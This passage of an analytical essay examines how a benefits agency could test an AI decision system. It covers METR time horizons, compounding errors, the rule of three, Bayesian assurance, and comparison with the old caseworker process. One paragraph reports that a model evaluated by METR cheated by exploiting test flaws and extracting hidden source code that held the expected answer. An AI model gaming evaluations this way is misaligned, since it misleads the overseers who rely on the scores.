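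Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, has a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%, although Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% figure at 4 hours. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the tasks by a factor of four or five. An 80% success rate would still be too low for deciding benefit claims. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50% success does not measure reliable performance, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

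Extending the curve to 99% success gives an extrapolation, not a measurement. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the fit as a logistic regression on the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, so shortening a task by a given factor always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. With Naam's figure, the odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours, so a task a quarter as long has four times the odds. Success at 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which requires a task of 16 hours divided by 99, or about 10 minutes. If the 80% horizon is 3 hours instead, the curve is flatter and the 99% horizon is about 4 minutes.

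| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon (arithmetic beyond the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 3 hours | at most about 4 minutes |
| The same, with Naam's figure | at least 16 hours | 4 hours | at most about 10 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, on an older set of tasks | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | about 7 seconds |

The results for Mythos are upper limits because its 50% horizon may be longer than 16 hours, which would flatten the curve further. The last row uses values from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its seven-second result is hard to believe, which shows how unreliable the extrapolation is. Still, it is plausible that a model that can attempt a two-day job is dependable only on much smaller pieces of it.

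These horizons are growing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, a 99% horizon of 4 minutes would grow to about half an hour within 11 months.

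The measurements are becoming less certain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result also depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Automatic scoring would count such a run as a success.

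Progress also seems slower where success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Deciding whether someone had good reason to leave a job also takes judgement, though of a more routine kind.

### How errors compound

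Deciding a claim may take many steps, such as reading a payslip, converting a weekly wage to a monthly one and looking up the right rule. If any wrong step makes the decision wrong and errors are independent, the chance of a correct decision is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
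| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99.0% |

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 82% of the time. To get 99.9% of 20-step decisions right, it must get each step right about 99.995% of the time. At the agency's break-even error rate of 0.12%, it could get about one step in 17,000 wrong.

Errors at different steps often affect the same cases, so multiplying the steps' success rates gives too pessimistic an estimate. If the same difficult 1% of claims went wrong at every step, 99% of decisions would still be right. Agents can also notice and correct mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the time horizon, attributes the horizon's growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

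Checks help in the same way. If a check after each step caught 90% of errors and the system then repaired them, the success rate would rise from 99% to 99.9% per step, and from 82% to 98% over 20 steps. The check must come before the step takes effect, since the agency can't easily recall a payment. It must also catch errors that the system misses, which a second copy of the same model may fail to do.

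Retries work well if failures are random and someone can tell when an attempt has failed. With an 80% chance of success each time, three independent attempts produce at least one success 99.2% of the time. But many failures recur on every attempt. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. No number of retries would raise its success rate on these tasks much above two-thirds.

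An agency without ground truth can't easily tell which of several decisions on a claim is right, so it might take a majority vote. Voting helps only on claims the system usually decides correctly. If the system decides a claim correctly in 80% of runs, a vote over five independent runs is right 94% of the time. If it decides the claim correctly in only 40% of runs, the vote is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

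### What a test cannot show about one institution's cases

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence from the exact configuration the institution will deploy. A published benchmark supplies these only for its own tasks. If the institution changes the model, the instructions or a connected database, it has to retest the affected parts, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold.

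Benchmark tasks also differ from office work in ways that usually make them easier. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of differences: its tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. A benefit claim involves a claimant and often an employer, it may have no answer that a program can score, and one mistake in handling it can leave someone without money.

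OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models, so an average across these jobs would be a poor guide to any one of them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

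Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with hours on METR's tasks. He raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would not close the whole gap.

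None of these tests can measure the error rate an AI system would have at the agency, which depends on the agency's mix of claims, the quality of its documents and the rules in force that month. They also do not show which errors the system shares with the caseworkers, or how much accuracy it will lose on live cases. They are better at ruling systems out. If rewording the same facts changes a system's decision, the agency can reject the system before using it on live claims. To screen systems this way, the agency can apply the methods of Rabanser and colleagues to its own past claims, running each one several times and rewording the claimant's statement. It will need reviewers to establish the right answers for a sample before it can measure calibration or discrimination.

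## How much trouble-free running is needed to prove a low error rate

Laboratory tests cannot measure the error rate on an agency's own claims, so the agency has to check decisions on those claims and count the errors. Even finding no errors proves little if the run is short. A system that wrongly decides 0.12% of claims, the agency's break-even rate, has an 89% chance of deciding 100 claims in a row correctly.

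### The rule of three

Suppose the system gets each claim wrong with probability p, and an error on one claim makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of n correct decisions in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/n after n independent cases without an error, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996). A thousand error-free cases support a bound of 0.3%. For very short runs, the rule slightly overstates the bound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, reports that after 20 error-free trials the rule gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many cases.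 *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by the consequences of their errors, gives 29 error-free trials for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% describes how hard the test is to pass. If the true error rate were above the bound, a run this clean would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. The 95% is easy to misread as the probability that the system is good enough, but that probability also depends on what the agency had reason to believe before the test.

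If reviewers find one error, the upper bound is the error rate at which they would find one error or none only 5% of the time. When the error rate p is small, solving e^(−np)(1 + np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 4.7, where n is the number of cases reviewed. If they find two errors, the brackets also include (np)²/2, and np rises to about 6.3.

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Checked claims needed to show a rate below 0.12% |
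|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 2,500 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 3,950 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 5,250 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | about 14,150 |

The agency should plan for more than the minimum, because a good system can easily fail a test that allows no errors. A system with half the permitted error rate, 0.06%, has only a 22% chance of deciding 2,500 claims without an error. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same kind of bound to AI control policies, warns that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the error rate approaches the limit. If the agency's system were wrong on 0.1% of claims, reviewers would have to check roughly 80,000 claims, finding about 80 errors, to show that the rate was below 0.12%.

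The agency also has to fix the number of claims in advance. A system with an error rate of 0.12% has a 5% chance of passing a test of 2,500 claims. If the agency restarts the test each time the system fails, the system has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method that avoids this problem by calculating an upper bound on the chance of a failure that testers have not yet seen. The bound is valid at every point in the test, so testers can check it after each case and stop once it is low enough. The agency would still have to repair or count the failures it had already seen, because the bound does not cover them. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which uses similar bounds, finds that they need only a small multiple of the usual sample.

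### Only checked cases count

Five weeks of claims is 100,000 cases. If someone established the right answer to every claim and found no errors, the cases would support an upper bound of 0.003% on the error rate, one-fortieth of the break-even rate. If reviewers instead check a random 500 claims a week, they will have checked 2,500 after five weeks, and the bound is 0.12% if they find no errors. The other 97,500 claims may show that the software doesn't crash, but they add no evidence about wrong decisions.

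Reviewers' mistakes weaken the bound further. If they notice only half the errors in the claims they check, finding none in 2,500 claims supports an upper bound of 0.24% on the error rate.

Automatic checks can cover every case, but they often test something easier than correctness. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), AI models translated plain-language descriptions into SysML v2, a language for specifying engineered systems. All 604 cases eventually passed a conformance check, which bounds the rate of failing that check at about 0.5%, but a translation could pass and still misrepresent what the user asked for. Similarly, a program could confirm that all 100,000 benefit decisions cite an existing rule without checking whether it is the right one.

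### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation requires that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion hours. To show that a system meets this requirement, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion failure-free hours. One unit running continuously would take about 340,000 years to accumulate them, and a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that, at that failure rate, testers would wait on average 1,141,550 years to see a single failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

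Faster testing shortens the wait for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, and to 16 days for one that receives one a month. Testing at that speed saves no time for a flight-control computer, which already processes ten or more inputs a second. A benefits system is more like the slow systems, since an AI model could process a year's claims quickly. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than running the program. Checking a claim that depends on why someone left a job can take weeks.

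Developers might also repair faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

The remaining shortcut is to write several versions of a program separately and take a majority vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Finding none in a test would not prove independence either. In Butler and Finelli's example, versions fail together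 once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if they were independent, yet a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal one such failure.

They conclude that engineers must either accept lower targets or give up measuring such reliability by experiment. This is convincing for flight controls, but it doesn't rule out testing for more modest targets. Testing against the agency's 0.12% limit takes thousands of checked claims, which is expensive but possible.

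### How long a clean record is likely to last

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem by predicting future performance. They considered a program with a constant but unknown failure rate, and an observer who knows nothing about it except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

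t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The formula follows if the observer starts by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. A program with rate λ runs for t₀ hours without failing with probability e^(−λt₀), so after a clean run of that length the observer weights each rate by this probability, which makes high rates less plausible than low ones. Averaging e^(−λt), the chance of running another t hours without failing, over the weighted rates gives the formula.

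When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. The program has a 9% chance of running another 10,000 hours without failing, and the observer can be 95% confident of no failure only for the next 53 hours. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer would need to have seen a billion already.

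If the agency's system made 2,500 correct decisions in a row, there would still be a roughly even chance of an error in the next 2,500 claims, less than a working day's worth. This is consistent with the rule of three, since a system at the 0.12% limit would average three errors in 2,500 claims. An agency that passes a system on this test should expect errors soon afterwards and be ready to correct them.

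Knowledge about how developers built the program can improve the forecast, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this knowledge has to be very strong. To give the program an even chance of lasting a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing, an observer essentially has to believe from the start that it will last that long. A developer's good record doesn't justify that much confidence. If all n of its earlier products met the target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give 86%, and even that assumes the new product is like the old ones.

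Repairing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In data from a command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and gaining confidence that it hasn't requires another long run of the program.

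People have often cited this work as setting a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect. By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and the test oracle trustworthy. For a benefits agency, the trustworthiness of the oracle is in doubt from the beginning.

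### Test miles for self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

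without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, if it matched the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths, or 400 years with the same fleet.

Proving a low rate takes far fewer miles when the event is more common. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show an injury rate no worse than that of human drivers.

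Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the 400-year figure "silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. They would cover 275 million miles in just over five months. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. At human drivers' rates, that distance would produce about 15 reported injuries but only 0.2 deaths, so Waymo's crash record can support claims about injuries long before it can support claims about deaths.

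Jones is right that a fleet of 100,000 cars collects evidence quickly, but Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could prove before selling the cars. A fleet that size is already on the road, where other people bear the risk of its failures.

The calculation also assumes that the cars and the conditions they drive in stay the same. Strigini, whose message Jones quotes, concedes that this is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful as a best case. If a developer has too little evidence for a claim even under ideal assumptions, it also has too little in practice.

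### Why 100,000 claims may count as 16,800

The rule of three requires independent cases, but similar benefit claims often arrive together. Suppose a factory closes and 100 former employees submit the same letter from their employer. A system that misinterprets the letter may decide all 100 claims wrongly, so 100 correct decisions on these claims are closer to one independent success than to 100.

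Survey statisticians correct for such groups by dividing the number of cases by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases in a group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors in the same group. With groups of 100 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so 100,000 claims count as about 16,800. A correlation of 0.05 may sound small. It means that if one claim in a group is wrong, each of the others has roughly a 5% chance of being wrong as well, about 40 times the break-even rate.

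| Correlation within groups of 100 | Effective number of claims | Bound after no errors in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | about 50,000 | 0.006% |
| 0.05 | about 16,800 | 0.018% |
| 0.2 | about 4,800 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

These bounds are rough, because the design effect measures the uncertainty of an average, and the right correction for a clean run depends on how the errors cluster. A clean run also contains no errors from which to estimate ρ, so the agency would have to estimate it from errors in earlier tests or choose a cautious value.

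It can avoid most of the loss by spreading its checks across groups. A random sample of 2,500 from the 100,000 claims would include only two or three from a typical group of 100. If reviewers instead checked 25 complete groups, the 2,500 claims would count as only about 420 independent claims at ρ = 0.05, and the upper bound on the error rate would rise from 0.12% to 0.7%.

Software failures can also cluster for other reasons. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) mentions that inputs may stay for a while in a region the software handles badly, or a first failure may corrupt the program's memory and cause more failures. The paper also finds that, in some circumstances, a run without failures justifies less confidence than a run with a few. One would expect a perfect record from a reliable system, but also from a system whose failures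 come in rare, long bursts, and a few isolated failures would be evidence against such bursts.

Changes in the claims or the software reduce the count further. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. So if seasonal workers file in January, five clean weeks in summer are weak evidence about that month. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests to use the software version under assessment. If a supplier replaces the model in the fourth week, the first three weeks no longer count towards the rule of three.

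### Combining a clean run with other evidence

The rule of three uses only the operating record, but an assessor usually also knows something about the design and earlier tests. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge, expressed as a prior, with the new results. However, a standard prior assigns a probability to every possible error rate, and few assessors can justify all those probabilities. When a test produces few or no errors, the conclusion depends heavily on them.

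Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires less information from the assessor. The assessor might state only that they are 80% confident that the error rate is no higher than 0.012%. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the error rate is no higher than a goal ε, and let p be the higher rate that the institution can tolerate. For a run of n cases without errors, the theorem of Zhao and colleagues gives a confidence of at least

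θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

that the error rate is within the tolerance. The formula assumes that a good system only just meets the goal and that a bad one only just exceeds the tolerance, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. The next table applies it to the agency, with a tolerance of 0.12% and a goal ten times stricter.

| Initial confidence that the error rate is 0.012% or lower | Error-free claims needed for 95% confidence that it is below 0.12% |
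|---|---|
| 10% | about 4,800 |
| 50% | about 2,700 |
| 80% | about 1,400 |
| 90% | about 700 |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs fewer than a third of the 2,500 claims that the rule of three requires, but one who starts at 50% needs more. For cars, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that a design is a hundred times safer than human drivers would need about 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the rule of three.

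Under this method, errors during the test greatly increase the amount of testing needed. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence and considers one error in a million claims the best rate any such system could achieve, the agency would need about 6,500 claims in total after a single error, compared with 700 if there were none. This is because, under the least favourable prior, a good system is now nearly perfect and so would hardly ever have made the error. Salako and Zhao also find that each extra failure adds a lot of testing.

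The more serious weakness is the initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems with similar checks turned out to be sound, or on a simple safety monitor that engineers can verify by conventional means. A self-driving car can have a monitor that stops it, but it's hard to see an equivalent for judging whether someone had good reason to leave a job. There is also no long record of similar AI systems deciding benefits. An agency that chose 90% to shorten the test would be assuming most of what the test was meant to prove.

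Salako and Zhao show that a long run of good results will eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in the system if the assessor doubts that cases are independent and starts with confidence below a certain level.

The method allows limited reuse of evidence after a change in context. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that moves to a new setting. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that the new setting is no worse than the old one. If the assessor ignores the old setting, 200 failure-free scenarios in the new one give 84% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Including 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this to about 90%. Further scenarios from the old setting add very little, because they cannot show whether the new one is harder.

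### Starting small and extending the claim

Airliners enter service with far less than a billion hours of testing. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes one way to justify this. A new type may have made only about 1,000 test flights, but regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of service with a few aircraft. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in another six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have since combined this idea with conservative Bayesian inference for self-driving cars.

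A clean record alone cannot support such rapid growth. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, it gives 95% confidence of no failure only for a further period one-nineteenth as long as the record. The argument for aircraft also relies on design checks, which give a substantial probability that the software contains no relevant faults. If that probability is 90%, the chance of no failure is at least 90% over any period.

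An AI system that interprets claimants' explanations will almost certainly get some of them wrong, so the agency can't make that argument. It can still use a staged rollout, but it must expect errors at every stage and measure their rate.

### Relying on more than testing

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Tests are only part of the evidence, which may also include mathematical proofs, checks on the development process and safeguards outside the system. Each kind of evidence depends on its own assumptions.

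Proof can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that must fail on no more than one input in a billion, which would normally take 3 billion tests to show. If developers can prove that the program is correct on all but a fraction w of inputs, they need to test only that fraction, where the acceptable failure rate is 1/w times as high. If w is one in a thousand, 3 million tests are enough.

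If programmed rules decided 90% of the agency's claims and had been proved correct, the AI system could be wrong on 1.2% of the remaining claims without pushing the overall error rate above 0.12%. Checking 250 of its decisions without finding an error would show that it met that limit. But the overall rate would hide the higher error rate for people with difficult claims, and errors at that rate would still cost more than automating those claims saved. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For example, proving that the software follows a rule doesn't help a claimant if the rule misstates the law.

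Evidence about the development process is harder to turn into a number. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. The standard also prescribes good practices, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much these improved the chances of success. They also argue that the impossibility of a statistical proof is no reason to accept a weaker one. In their view, an argument that leaves engineers with limited confidence in a flight-control system is useful because it shows how uncertain they should be.

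Safeguards can reduce the harm from errors, but they may miss the same ones. *R-BED* therefore recommends allowing for the full possible range of joint failures unless there is evidence that the failures are independent. If an AI system is wrong on 2% of claims and a caseworker on 3%, both could be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 2% of claims.

Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design the wider system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance that engineers should never assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs better protection also needs separate safety mechanisms. Letting the AI system approve claims but not refuse them follows the same principle. The agency could show that such a system met the error tolerance of about 1.7% with about 180 error-free checks, or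 about 370 if reviewers found two errors.

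## What agreement between the old and new systems shows

Establishing the right answer to a claim is slow, but a parallel run gives the agency two answers to every claim at little extra cost. An AI system that agrees with the old process (the programmed rules and the caseworkers together) on 98.8% of claims isn't necessarily 98.8% accurate, because the old process makes errors too.

### The old system as an answer key

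Computer scientists proposed this kind of comparison for programs whose output nobody could check directly. In 1981, Davis and Weyuker described the pseudo-oracle, a second program written separately to the same specification and run on the same inputs. Weyuker developed the idea in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). If the two programs give different answers, at least one is wrong and the programmers know which input to investigate, but matching answers could both be wrong.

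The old process is a pseudo-oracle that the agency already has, but it is weaker than a program written for the purpose because the AI system may have learned from the old process's decisions, in which case the two are not independent. The comparison also requires questions with one right answer, as there usually is for whether to approve a claim and for how much. Two letters explaining the same decision can differ in every sentence and both be acceptable, so comparing them word for word would mostly produce false alarms.

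### What the disagreement rate implies

Suppose the old process is wrong on a share e of claims, the AI system is wrong on a share n, and the two disagree on a share d. Three things follow:

- n ≤ e + d, because whenever the AI system is wrong, either the old process is wrong too or the two disagree.
- e ≤ n + d, by the same reasoning with the two exchanged, so n ≥ e − d.
- d ≤ e + n, because at least one of them is wrong in every disagreement, so n ≥ d − e.

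If the old process has an error rate of e and the two systems disagree on a fraction d of cases, the AI system's error rate is between |e − d| and e + d. For example, if the old process is wrong on 1.4% of claims and the two disagree on 1.2%, the AI system's error rate is between 0.2% and 2.6%. At the low end, the AI system is right in every disagreement and repeats the old process's errors on only 0.2% of claims. At the high end, it is wrong in every disagreement and also repeats all the old errors.

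The upper limit can never be lower than e, so agreement alone can't show that the new system is better than the old one, however closely the two agree. But a disagreement rate more than twice the old error rate does show that the new system is worse. If the two disagreed on 3% of claims, for example, the AI system would have to be wrong on at least 1.6% of all claims.

The agency probably doesn't know the old error rate precisely either. If it knows only that e is between 1% and 3%, and the two systems disagree on 1.2% of cases, the AI system's error rate could be anywhere from zero to 4.2%.

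### Reviewing the disagreements

To narrow this range, somebody has to find out which system was right. Suppose the agency runs both systems on 100,000 claims over five weeks, and senior reviewers examine all 1,200 disagreements.

| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| The systems agree | 98,800 |
| They disagree and only the AI system is wrong | 300 |
| They disagree and only the old process is wrong | 850 |
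| They disagree and both are wrong | 50 |

In the last group, both systems might approve a claim but calculate different wrong amounts. The reviewers found 350 errors by the AI system and 900 by the old process, so the AI system's error rate is 0.55 percentage points lower.

This difference doesn't depend on the 98,800 claims that nobody reviewed. Where the systems give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so any shared error adds one to each system's total. Reviewing the disagreements therefore shows which system makes fewer errors, and by how much, but not how many errors either makes in total.

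The difference in error rates may be enough to decide whether to switch. If AI errors and caseworker errors cost the same, the AI system at least breaks even as long as its error rate is no more than 0.12 percentage points above the caseworkers', and here it is 0.55 points below. Shared errors matter more if the costs differ. On the earlier figures of $16,010 for an AI error and $10,025 for a caseworker's, each shared error costs $5,985 more after the switch, so about 900 of them among the 100,000 claims would cancel out the gain from switching.

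If the systems had disagreed on only a few claims, the difference might have been luck. The usual test for this, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the claims that exactly one system got wrong. If the systems were equally accurate, each of these claims would be as likely to count against one as against the other, like a coin toss. With x errors by the new system alone and y by the old one alone, the test statistic is

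(x − y)² / (x + y) = (300 − 850)² / 1,150 ≈ 263

Two equally accurate systems would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the AI system's advantage. The 95% confidence interval for that advantage is 0.48 to 0.62 percentage points.

Running both systems on the same claims also greatly reduces the number of claims that reviewers must check. Suppose the true error rates were 1.4% and 0.85%, and the agency estimated each from a separate random sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, reviewers would have to establish the right answer to nearly 5,800 claims for each system, or about 11,500 in total. If both systems process the same claims, about 3,000 claims are enough, and reviewers need to examine only the 36 or so on which the systems disagree.

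Like the rule of three, the calculation assumes that the claims are independent. It also assumes that the reviewers are right, so they shouldn't know which system gave which answer. People who have spent years with the old process may side with it in doubtful cases.

An AI system that makes fewer errors overall can still leave some people worse off. The old process would have given the right decision to the 300 claimants whose claims only the AI system got wrong. If most of them are self-employed, the agency can leave self-employed people's claims with caseworkers and keep most of the improvement.

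### Errors hidden in the agreed claims

Suppose both systems are wrong on 0.5% of the claims on which they agree. That makes 494 hidden errors, more than the 350 AI errors that the reviewers found. The AI system's true error rate would be 0.84% instead of 0.35%, and the old process's would be about 1.4%. Later events will seldom expose these errors, because the agency doesn't see what would have happened if it had decided a claim differently.

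To find shared errors, reviewers have to check claims that seem to have nothing wrong with them. If they check a random 600 and find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the rate of shared errors, so there could still be up to 494 of them. If they find three, the best estimate of the rate is 0.5%, but the result is consistent with anything from 0.1% to 1.5%.

The agency could get a better estimate by dividing the same 1,800 reviews differently. If reviewers checked a random 200 of the disagreements, they could still estimate the AI system's visible errors to within about 70. The remaining 1,600 reviews could go to agreed claims, and finding no errors there would lower the bound on hidden errors from 494 to about 185. However, reviewers would find fewer faults to repair.

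In the 1990s, new tests that amplified DNA seemed to detect chlamydia infections that the accepted method, growing the bacteria in a culture, had missed. Medical laboratories therefore retested the specimens on which the two methods disagreed, but made the mistake of assuming, without checking, that the methods were right when they agreed. Hadgu (1996), in *The Lancet*, criticised this practice, known as discrepant analysis, for biasing the results in favour of the new test.

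The agency's figures show how the bias arises. If the old process's decisions are treated as correct, the AI system starts with 1,200 errors. Reviewing the disagreements can only lower that number, because claims on which the two systems agree are never re-marked as wrong. Even a reviewer who tossed a coin for each disputed claim would decide about 600 in the AI system's favour, cutting its apparent error rate from 1.2% to 0.6% without any new information.

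The bias gets worse if the person or system settling the disagreements makes the same mistakes as the new system. Laboratories often settled them with another DNA-amplifying test, and an agency might be tempted to use another language model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to mark other models on questions with known answers. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marking model, because wrong answers that matched its own counted as right. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers counted as wrong on questions the marking model had got wrong. The overstatement was particularly large for some models from the same company as the marking model.

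Using the old process as an answer key can also make a better system look worse than it is. With 494 shared errors, the AI system is 99.16% accurate but agrees with the old process only 98.8% of the time.

### How often separate systems make the same mistakes

If the two systems' errors were independent, the agency could almost ignore shared errors. With error rates of 1.4% and 0.85%, both systems would be wrong on only about 12 of the 100,000 claims.

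Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes 27 programs that failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Students at two universities wrote the programs to the same specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test inputs before the main run of a million, and individually the programs were very reliable.

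Two programs can fail on the same input even if they were developed independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program is a sign that the input is hard and that the other is more likely to fail too. The probability that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of difficulty, which measures how much the same inputs tend to be hard for both.

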